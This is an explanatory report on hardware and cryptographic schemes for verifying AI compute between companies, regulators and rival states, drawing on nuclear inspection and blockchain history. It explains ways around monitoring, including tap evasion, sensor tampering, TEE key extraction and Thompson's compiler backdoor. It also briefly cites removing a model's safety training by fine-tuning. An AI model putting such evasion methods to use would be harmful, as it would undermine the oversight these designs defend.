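A single key holder can still make a forgery even if a log can expose it. A stricter rule requires k of n key holders to agree. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes such a rule for firmware updates. The chip stores n public keys. It hashes each update, checks the signatures, ignores unknown and repeated signers, and accepts the update once it finds k valid signatures. Minor changes could need fewer signatures than major ones.

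The parties can also split a single key. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to use it. A dealer picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line f(x) = 7 + 4x. The holders receive f(1) = 11, f(2) = 15 and f(3) = 19. Any two of them can work out the line and find f(0) = 7, but one holder alone cannot, because every possible key has some line that passes through that holder's point. Real threshold signature schemes use very large numbers and let the holders produce a signature without putting the key together. The dealer would know the whole key, so the holders should generate it jointly.

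Suppose that three parties each have a 5% chance of helping to sign a forgery, whether through theft, bribery or government orders, and that these chances are independent. The probability of a forgery is:

- if any one party can sign alone, 1 − 0.95^3 = 14.3%
- if two must sign, 3 × 0.05^2 × 0.95 + 0.05^3 = 0.7%
- if all three must sign, 0.05^3 = 0.0125%

Adding parties therefore makes forgery more likely if each of them can sign alone. Trust lists of certificate authorities have this weakness.

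The low figures depend on independence. Suppose that all three parties keep their keys in hardware security modules from one supplier, and that there is a 2% chance of a flaw that lets an attacker use all three keys. The risk becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × the earlier figure:

| Signatures needed | Independent parties | With a 2% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 14.3% | 16.0% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 2.7% |
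| 3 of 3 | 0.0125% | 2.0% |

Requiring the third signature makes a forgery 58 times less likely if the parties are independent, but it hardly helps if they share a supplier. Sharing a government can remove the benefit altogether. For example, if the only danger is a 5% chance that one government orders all three parties to sign, the risk is 5% however many signatures the rule requires. A regulator should therefore ask where the key holders are and whose equipment they use before asking how many there are.

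Dividing the power to sign updates also gives more parties the power to block them, including urgent security fixes. If each of three parties has an independent 5% chance of refusing or being unreachable, a rule that requires all three signatures fails 14.3% of the time, while a rule that requires any two of the three fails 0.7% of the time. The chip's designer must also still be trusted, because the chip counts the signatures and could be built to accept an update with none.

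### Letting the verifier approve the software

On most chips, the maker alone approves firmware. Baker and colleagues suggest that this authority could pass to the verifier through key revocation, which is already a common function of cryptographic systems. The maker might, for example, sign one last update that installs the verifier's key and revokes its own. After that, neither a thief with the maker's key nor a government that gives the maker orders could install new firmware.

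The verifier would take on a lot of work. It would need the source code, people able to review it, a way to approve security fixes quickly, and reference values that do not come from the maker. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier and the prover create the reference values together by simulating an approved start-up in a protected environment, so that the prover's code stays secret.

The company under inspection would have good reason to object, because a regulator that alone approves firmware could approve a version that copies the company's models or shuts down its chips. Requiring signatures from both the regulator and the company would prevent that, although the company could then refuse to sign changes it disliked. Both would still rely on the maker for the factory keys, the circuits and the boot code that is supposed to enforce the revocation. If the maker's key is permanently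 fixed in that boot code, the transfer is impossible.

### Open designs for security chips

Outsiders can examine the layers below the firmware more easily if the design is public. Two examples are OpenTitan, an open design for a root of trust, and Caliptra, an open root of trust for data-centre chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) argues that a patient, open process could produce much more secure chips than commercial development, in which makers rush to release products and buyers are poorly equipped to judge security. Open projects usually have little money, but governments and philanthropists could easily fund them.

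A published design can still contain a weakness that someone planted. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the NSA did this to two published US encryption standards. They recommend a review by countries that distrust one another, in which the designers justify every choice. The most suspicious countries might accept only a new design that they had worked on together.

The manufactured chip may also differ from the published design. Baker and colleagues warn that an open root of trust could be a decoy, present on the chip but not properly connected to the rest of it. Inspectors would have to take apart sampled chips and trace the connections. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Inspectors could work faster by stripping many copies at once, each down to a different layer, but they would need more microscopes and destroy more chips. Scanning only the security block would be cheaper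 but could miss a decoy.

An open design doesn't help with chips already in use. Baker and colleagues illustrate the cost of replacing insecure chips with the example of 4 million chips, roughly the number Nvidia shipped to data centres in 2023. At $30,000 each, replacing them would cost $120 billion.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

It may be cheaper to leave the AI chip as it is and put the verification in separate hardware. Petrie and Aarne developed one such proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), in reports for ARIA, a British research funding agency. An openly designed guarantee processor reads data from the AI chip, checks them against agreed rules and signs the result. A secure enclosure shows whether anyone has tampered with the hardware, and some versions would permanently disable the AI chip if someone broke in.

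Petrie and Aarne consider the network interface the most promising place for outside developers to put the guarantee processor, because data pass through it on their way to other servers. To enforce a limit on training computation, the processors could count operations like this:

1. Each guarantee processor starts with a new identifier and a count of zero, then counts the operations its own AI chip performs.

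2. When the AI chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches a list of every count it knows.

3. The receiving processor adds any new identifiers to its own list. For an identifier it already has, it keeps the higher count.

4. The sum of the list is the most computation that could have contributed to the data.

Keeping a separate count for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, chip A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. A list of separate counts gives the right answer, 3,000. For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes. A company could still hide the results of an earlier training run in data it brings in from outside, so an auditor might have to vouch for those data.

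Petrie and Aarne estimate that a major development effort would cost $10–100 million. They guess that AI companies would start to find flexHEG a significant burden if it raised their costs by more than 1–2%, or 5% if regulation required it. With high-level support, the limit might be 20%.

The schedule is harder to meet. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027. They thought deployment could take two to four years if flexHEG proved easy to add to existing systems. Building it into new AI chips and waiting for them to replace older ones could take 3.7 to 7.9 years. If a chipmaker began in December 2026, the replacement would therefore finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests a defence contract that the US government could compel Nvidia to prioritise. That might save time, but a rival state would have little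 reason to trust the resulting hardware.

For agreements between rivals, Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs of countries each supply a guarantee processor. The AI chip would lock if the two outputs differed, so a back door in one processor would not be enough to cheat. They think that raising the added cost from, say, 5% to 10% would not rule out this design. However, either bloc could stop the other's chips by making its own processor disagree. With three processors from different makers, two could outvote a faulty one. Countries outside the blocs would still have to trust the blocs not to collude.

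FlexHEG also depends on whoever oversees production. Under Aarne and Petrie's proposal, each bloc would station staff in the factories, someone other than the manufacturer would test every processor, and customers would receive randomly chosen devices. Inspectors would also examine about one in 1,000 finished devices in detail. If 1,000 devices had been altered, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of examining at least one of them.

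The enclosure may be the weakest part. Petrie and Aarne found only four products on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for protecting cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken them, but it is unclear whether they would withstand an attack by a state. They would also need to be adapted for AI chips, which give off far more heat.

### Three decades of work on warhead inspection

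Nuclear arms control shows how hard it is to build electronics that two rival countries both trust. A future treaty might require a country to prove to an inspector that a warhead is genuine before dismantling it. Radiation measurements could prove this, but would also reveal secrets of the warhead's design. To avoid this, researchers have worked since around 1990 on information barriers, which are devices that measure the warhead, conceal the data and display only "pass" or "fail".

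*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that almost thirty years of work had produced no widely accepted system. The host must be sure that the measuring device cannot leak secrets, and the inspector must be sure that it has no hidden switch for faking a pass. The inspector may want to examine the device after the measurement, which is when the host least wants to hand it over. In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), Glaser explains that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the inspection site can always produce a green light.

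Most of the prototypes were too complex to check thoroughly. One American system used five computers, and its successor ran a version of Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser instead built a device around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has only 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have reconstructed the complete circuit. The processor's designers are also very unlikely to have planted a back door in the 1970s for an inspection nobody had yet planned. The device clearly distinguished a reference source from a slightly different one in 150 measurements of each. An H100 has about 19 million times as many transistors as a 6502, which could compare two hashes for an AI inspector but could not re-run a modern AI model.

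Existing arms control has worked with equipment that inspectors could barely check. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules of the New START treaty between the United States and Russia. Inspectors had to send their equipment to the host country 30 days early. The host could spend eight hours partly taking it apart with an inspector present. The host also stored the equipment between uses. The inspectors' main test was whether the detectors responded to a radiation source. The treaty allowed only simple neutron counts, mainly to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear.

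Vavrek and colleagues tested a stronger check for future treaties. The inspector runs the device with a secret, random series of settings, gives the device to the host, and repeats the series after getting it back. If the outputs differ by more than chance would explain, someone has probably tampered with the device. In one simulated attack, the host altered a software library so that the device counted 10% of radiation events twice during the hour of the inspection. A warhead with 10% of its nuclear material missing could have passed. Hashing the inspection program would not have revealed the attack, because the program had not changed. Repeating the series revealed it because the settings included different clock times. An AI regulator could test its own monitoring devices in the same way.

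The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* describes Kemp and colleagues' method of protecting a warhead's secrets with a physical form of hashing that needs no electronics or software.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) expects that, with substantial preparation, AI verification would be no harder than the problems that nuclear arms control has managed. States would need secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets. They would also need to set up an incomplete verification system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly later.

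The comparison with nuclear inspection has a limit, however. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* points out that nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, but inspectors in an AI data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes prohibited computations from permitted ones. They would have to rely on electronics to tell the two apart, and efforts at warhead inspection never produced electronics that all sides trusted.

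### Comparing results from separately trusted devices

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from MIRI, recommends putting much less effort into AI chips or general-purpose processors that two rival states can both trust. The draft quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. In Cankaya's design, each side trusts only its own devices, and the two sides compare the results:

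1. The verifier installs network taps on the cables that connect the AI servers to the outside. These simple devices hash all the traffic.

2. The hashes leave the building through an optical fibre. A splitter copies the signal to the prover, which recomputes the hashes to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else.

3. The prover keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it, and a list of what it contained.

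4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The prover feeds the matching data into an isolated facility on its own site, where each side has its own computers.

5. Each side's computers check the data against the hashes, repeat the AI computation and test whether it complied with the rules.

6. A result leaves the facility only if the two sides' computers agree. If they disagree, the parties investigate.

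The verifier's device could still hide a message in the timing or colour of its light pulses. The prover therefore converts each outgoing signal to electricity and then into new light pulses. A second splitter returns a copy to the verifier, which can confirm that the content has not changed.

The two sides jointly inspect only simple parts, such as splitters, one-way links and enclosures. The simplest splitter is only fused glass fibres, so it contains no logic that could hide a switch, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope. Cankaya also suggests that the taps sign roots like those of a transparency log, so that the prover cannot discard hashes before they reach the verifier.

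Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the AI hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take only weeks or months to deploy. The design is not yet ready for laboratory attack tests.

Tapping only the outside connections keeps the amount of data manageable. Baker and colleagues note that traffic between individual AI chips runs to terabytes a second, and even server-level traffic could fill a 1-terabyte drive in ten seconds. They consider it an unsolved problem to tell from such recordings whether a cluster ran only the declared work.

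Each side still has to trust its own suppliers. The verifier's devices are also in the prover's building, so the design needs guards, cameras and random inspections to stop either side from tampering with the other's equipment. The isolated facility could also bring back the dilemma of the information barrier, because the verifier's computers may hold the company's model weights after a check. The company will not want those computers to leave, but the verifier may want to remove them and examine them for tampering.

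### The covert-adversary argument

Cankaya does not expect the system to block every attack. The design assumes a covert adversary, a model from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell in which a cheat wants to stay hidden. Such an adversary has no reason to cheat if:

chance of detection × cost of exposure > expected gain

Suppose a secret training run would benefit a state by 10 units and exposure would harm it by 50. Any chance of detection above 20% should then deter the state. Random checks can be enough because the verifier needs to catch the state only once.

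Faults weaken this deterrent, because a broken chip or a software error can also make a hash fail to match. With a 30% chance of detection, the expected loss from cheating is 15, which exceeds the gain of 10. If the state could pass off half of its detected violations as faults, the expected loss would fall to 7.5, which is less than the gain. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to measure the usual rate of false alarms and agree beforehand how to investigate a mismatch.

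The gain could also be too large for any realistic penalty to outweigh. A state that expected a lasting military advantage from one secret run might accept being caught, especially if it could finish before other states responded. The risk of being caught would also not deter a state that openly disconnected the taps, though other states would know it had done so.

A more basic objection is that the design covers only data centres the verifier knows about, because its taps must be installed in the building whose traffic they record. Cankaya assumes that, in the worst case, a government and all of its country's companies work together against the verifier. Such an alliance would also be well placed to build a secret data centre.

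Baker and colleagues expect a cheating state to choose the route least likely to expose it. If taps would catch a forbidden run at a declared site 95% of the time, but searches would find a hidden site only 10% of the time, the state would do better to build the hidden site. In the example above, its expected loss would be 5 for a gain of 10, and better taps would not change that.

Finding hidden sites requires evidence about where chips go. Aarne and Petrie propose an international registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, with national intelligence agencies looking for violations. The registry would have to start with factory output, so the verifier would again depend on the chipmakers' records unless inspectors watched production themselves.

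## Deciding whether the remaining trust is acceptable

Every remedy so far leaves the verifier depending on somebody, even if only the supplier of its own network taps. Critics say cryptographic schemes therefore hide trust instead of removing it. Supporters reply that the purpose is to move trust, because a few named and audited companies can be safer to rely on than an operator who answers to nobody. Someone judging a proposal needs to know when moving trust is an improvement.

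### The case that these schemes hide trust

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, gave the critics their classic example. Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how to put a back door into a program whose source code looks clean. The attack uses the compiler, which is itself a program that somebody has to compile:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password that opens any account.

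2. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would notice this, so the attacker adds a further change. Whenever the compiler compiles its own source code, it puts both changes into the new copy.

3. The attacker compiles the altered source once, installs the result as the official compiler, and deletes both changes from the source.

From then on the source code shows no sign of the back door, but every compiler built from it adds one. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code makes untrusted code safe, and that a flaw planted in microcode would be almost impossible to detect. He suggested that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software. An auditor who approves the source code of an attested AI service faces the same problem, even if the build is reproducible.

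David A. Wheeler later developed a test for this attack. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (van Wyk, 2005) quotes his summary of it. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, trusted compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. The first result may differ from the suspect file because compilers translate code differently, but it should behave the same and so produce the same output. If the final file matches the suspect one bit for bit, the source code describes it accurately.

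In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Evron (2009) objected to Wheeler that the problem continues above and below the compiler until someone takes something on blind faith. Wheeler answered that "compiler" can reasonably include other components, so the test covers them too. This works as long as the tester can find an independent second version of each component. A regulator can easily find another compiler, but nobody makes an independent version of the H100 to compare it with.

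Another criticism of relying on trusted parties is their cost. Szabo (2001), in *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes*, drew on his experience of building a certificate authority. Verisign, the most popular early authority, charged several hundred dollars for a certificate, while the security software cost users a few dollars. Szabo therefore advises engineers to work out what the trusted parties will cost, and how they could fail, before designing the cryptography.

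Szabo also recommends replacing "trusts" with "is vulnerable to", which he credits to Alan Karp, Mark Miller and others. This makes explicit what the NSA's definition of "trusted" implies. He accepts that the substitution is unfair where trust rests on good evidence, as with armour that has passed many tests. Outsiders have no such evidence for much of an AI chip. Gloria Z argues that unless outsiders can audit the hardware, TEEs have "only shifted trust to the hardware vendors".

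### What happened with blockchains

Blockchains are an ambitious attempt to do without trusted parties. A public blockchain such as Bitcoin is a shared record of transactions kept by many computers, and no single company can rewrite it. Participants called miners compete to add new entries in return for payment. *Blockchain as a confidence machine* (De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers, 2020) examines whether such a system is "trustless", as its supporters say.

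De Filippi and colleagues distinguish trust from confidence. People who trust someone know they could be let down and choose to take the risk, while people who have confidence in a system expect it to work and don't think about the risk. A blockchain produces confidence, but they argue that this confidence still depends on trusting the large mining pools and exchanges, the core developers, the holders of the currency, and regulators. In September 2019 the three largest mining pools controlled nearly half of Bitcoin's computing power.

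In 2013, two versions of Bitcoin's software disagreed and the network split in two. The largest mining pools agreed to go back to the older version, which settled which record would survive. They rescued the system by using the kind of majority control that Bitcoin's users fear from an attacker. An AI verification scheme will need people with similar power, because somebody has to revoke keys and approve urgent fixes. The designers should name those people before an emergency happens.

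de Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2025), in *How to Govern the Confidence Machine?*, find the same pattern across the history of the web. Strangers on the early web had little reason to trust one another, so large platforms stepped in to police them. Users then found that the platforms' commercial interests often conflicted with their own, and governments responded with data protection laws. Each new technology moved the problem and brought new costs of governing it. This history supports the critics' claim that trust never disappears, but it doesn't show that the new arrangement was always worse than the old one.

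### When moving trust helps

Szabo's essay also contains much of the supporters' case. He accepts that every security protocol has trusted parties, but considers it a big win to replace a complicated trusted party with simpler ones plus mathematics. He is enthusiastic about attestation for servers. The user still has to trust the maker of the secure hardware, but that maker does not run the server or install its software. An operator who wants to lie therefore needs the maker's help or a stolen key.

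That argument depends on the two parties really being separate. It is strong when a small AI company rents attested machines that contain another company's chips. It weakens when the operator designs its own chips, as Google does, and it can fail when one government has power over both parties.

Financial penalties for lying can also make a trusted party more reliable. Hartnell and Battaglia (2024), in *Verifiable Off-Chain Governance*, propose them for online organisations whose members vote on decisions. They favour TEEs but concede that using a single one concentrates trust in one piece of hardware and its manufacturer. In their design, several operators each put down a deposit and run the same task. The system accepts a result if, for example, three of five operators agree on it, and takes the deposit of any operator that submitted a different result.

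If three operators conspire, however, the two honest ones lose their deposits. Hartnell and Battaglia guard against this by publishing the code, inputs and results so that anyone can dispute them. An AI company would refuse to publish its model, so a regulator using this scheme would need another way to learn which operators had lied. The deposits would also have to exceed the gain from cheating, which is feasible for a commercial service but hardly feasible for a government.

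Moving trust to a new party is an improvement if that party gains little from lying and someone independent could expose the lie. Chipmakers usually gain little from lying when the verifier is a customer. But outsiders could expose only some lies, because they can find flaws in products but cannot see the factory's certification records.

### Objections about power and fairness

Even an accurate scheme can put too much power in the wrong hands. Ansari warns that remote shut-off and location locks would give a few chip-producing states, chiefly the United States, control over equipment that the rest of the world needs. Large AI companies could also influence the rules to keep out smaller competitors and academic researchers. The World Privacy Forum raises a similar but milder concern about who controls C2PA's trust list.

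The best reply is to divide the authority. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, wants several parties to sign before anyone can slow down a chip or revoke its licence, much as the locks on nuclear weapons require more than one authorised person to agree. He also wants open technical standards, so that no single company controls the checks. These measures would make the rules harder to abuse, although the chipmaker would still have designed the mechanism that enforces them. Ansari adds that better engineering alone cannot resolve the political objections, and that nobody has worked out in detail how to share the power to disable chips.

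A related fear is that governments would use the hardware for surveillance. Vipra, whose 2024 work Gomes cites, argues that effective controls would let a state watch and shut down any computing it found inconvenient, including ordinary business. Vipra also expects the hardware to be put to new uses over time, as surveillance tools tend to be. Heim, whom Gomes also cites, thinks a remote off-switch could discourage even allied countries from buying the chips.

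Gloria Z answers that attestation can reduce surveillance, since inspectors don't have to read anyone's conversations. Citizens could even use the method to check that their government isn't using AI to spy on them. This protection lasts as long as the approved software stays the same. A government could order a new version that copies conversations, and that version would also attest correctly. Gomes therefore proposes a public log of every enforcement action, laws that expire unless legislators renew them, and seats for civil society groups with access to the logs. These would help people notice a change of purpose, but the circuit would remain in the chip even after the law expired.

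Countries that make no chips have their own objection. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, warns of a verification system that poorer countries "can use but cannot govern". He cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had regions with GPUs. China and the United States together had 49 cloud regions with GPUs, and the rest of the world had 52.

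He suggests that bodies such as the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the South American bloc Mercosur set up their own authorities to check attestations and settle disputes. Smaller countries could share experts, much as regional registries allocate internet addresses. This would give those countries a say in which evidence counts and what happens after a failure. But their authorities would still be checking keys that Nvidia, Intel or AMD had certified, so the countries would be as vulnerable to these chipmakers as before.

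The last objection is that regulators will concentrate on what chips can measure. The EU's AI Act, which both Ansari and Gomes discuss, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Retraining a finished model for a new purpose usually takes less than 1% of the original computation, or less than 10^23 operations for a model at the threshold. It can take so little that no plausible computation limit would catch it. In an experiment that Gomes cites, Qi and colleagues weakened a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20.

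A company could also train a large model above the threshold, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller one that stays below. Ansari replies that regulators should keep adjusting the thresholds and eventually add tests of what models can do. That is a good answer for models that a company keeps on its own servers, where attestation can link the tested model to the one in use, but it does little for models that people download and run at home. The model-sharing site Hugging Face already hosted more than two million public models in 2025.

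### The same attestation in three settings

Suppose an AI service runs published software on Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs and sends a fresh attestation to anyone who asks. The attestation's value depends on who is asking.

| | AI service and its customers | National regulator and company | Two rival states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely cheat | An employee who copies conversations, or a service that cuts costs | A company that hides a training run or disables a filter | A government that trains a secret model with its companies' help |
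| Who has physical access | The service or its cloud provider | The company under inspection | The state under inspection |
| Whose government can lean on the maker | The United States, which matters to customers who fear it | The United States, which helps an American regulator more than a foreign one | The United States, which may be one of the two rivals |
| What would have to be true to accept the attestation | Outsiders have audited the software, and customers' devices check every report | Someone independent guards and counts the machines, and the regulator can punish lies | Neither side relies on the other's chips, guards or suppliers, and both can look for hidden sites |

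For most customers, this attestation is adequate once outsiders have audited the software. A dishonest employee would have to extract a key from a guarded server or get a change past the auditors, and would gain little from most people's conversations. Customers can reasonably accept some weaknesses. Szabo gives the example of SSH, a tool for logging in to remote computers, whose designers accepted that an attacker could intercept the very first connection. SSH needed no certificate authorities, and he knew of no case in which anyone had exploited this weakness to violate a user's privacy. Physical attacks on a guarded server may be a similarly acceptable risk for someone who wants help with a private letter, but a dissident hiding from a government should be more careful.

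Gloria Z points out that an AI company gains little from making such a product robust against the most powerful attackers. Ordinary customers will therefore pay for the security they need, but probably not for more.

A regulator deals with a company that has more to gain and keeps the machines in its own building. Ansari proposes that evading the rules should cost such a company more than obeying them. The cheap TEE.fail attack showed that the chips alone don't meet that standard. The regulator would have to raise the cost of evasion with seals, cameras and guards who don't work for the company.

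But a regulator, unlike a customer, can also question employees under oath and demand cloud providers' billing records. Ansari describes tests in which software recognised AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, across ten kinds of model. The operators in those tests cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who disguise their work. The regulator can treat an attestation as one source of evidence among several, and investigate if they contradict each other. Ansari rates TEEs as a strong fit for domestic regulation but thinks they need more research before regulators can depend on them, and advises governments not to write laws that assume this research is finished.

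Between rival states, the same attestation fails for a different reason depending on which state is inspecting. If China inspects an American data centre, Washington could order Nvidia to certify keys that are not in any chip. If the United States inspects a Chinese data centre, it may trust Nvidia's certificates, but China has the machines and can extract their keys. China would also worry that Washington had a backdoor into the chips, as it did over Nvidia's H20.

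Ansari argues that a treaty needs hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, but not hardware that nobody can break. On this view, a state could take apart a few chips in a laboratory but not thousands. This underestimates the harm from a few stolen keys, since an attacker could use each key stolen with the TEE.fail method to vouch for a whole server of GPUs. Ansari considers a back door planted during production the more serious danger, and a seal on the finished chip would not reveal one.

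The difference between the settings can be put in numbers. Suppose that before seeing any report, the verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that the prover is cheating. An honest prover passes the check 99% of the time, and a cheat passes with probability a. After a valid report:

probability of cheating = 0.1a ÷ (0.1a + 0.9 × 0.99)

For three invented values of a, this gives:

- if 1% of cheats could pass, 0.1%
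- if 20% could pass, 2.2%
- if 80% could pass, 8.2%

The customer might be in the first situation and the rival state in the last. Both have received the same valid signature, but it removes almost all of the customer's suspicion and little of the rival state's. The rival state also has far more to lose if it is wrong.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more hopeful about verification between rival states. They make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that states can spread training across many small data centres and that treaties may have to cover secret military uses of AI. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Detailed rules for AI weapons would remain very hard to verify.

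One of their schemes requires simple, purpose-built verification devices in data centres, plus a separate data centre, checked by both sides, that can test secret data without revealing it. Like Cankaya's design, this would make the verifier less dependent on the AI chips' own reports. The scheme would also need political support while chip production is still concentrated enough for governments to insist on such equipment. Five years of work starting in December 2026 would end in late 2031. Ansari estimates that the opportunity closes in about 2032 in the pessimistic case and about 2036 in the optimistic one.
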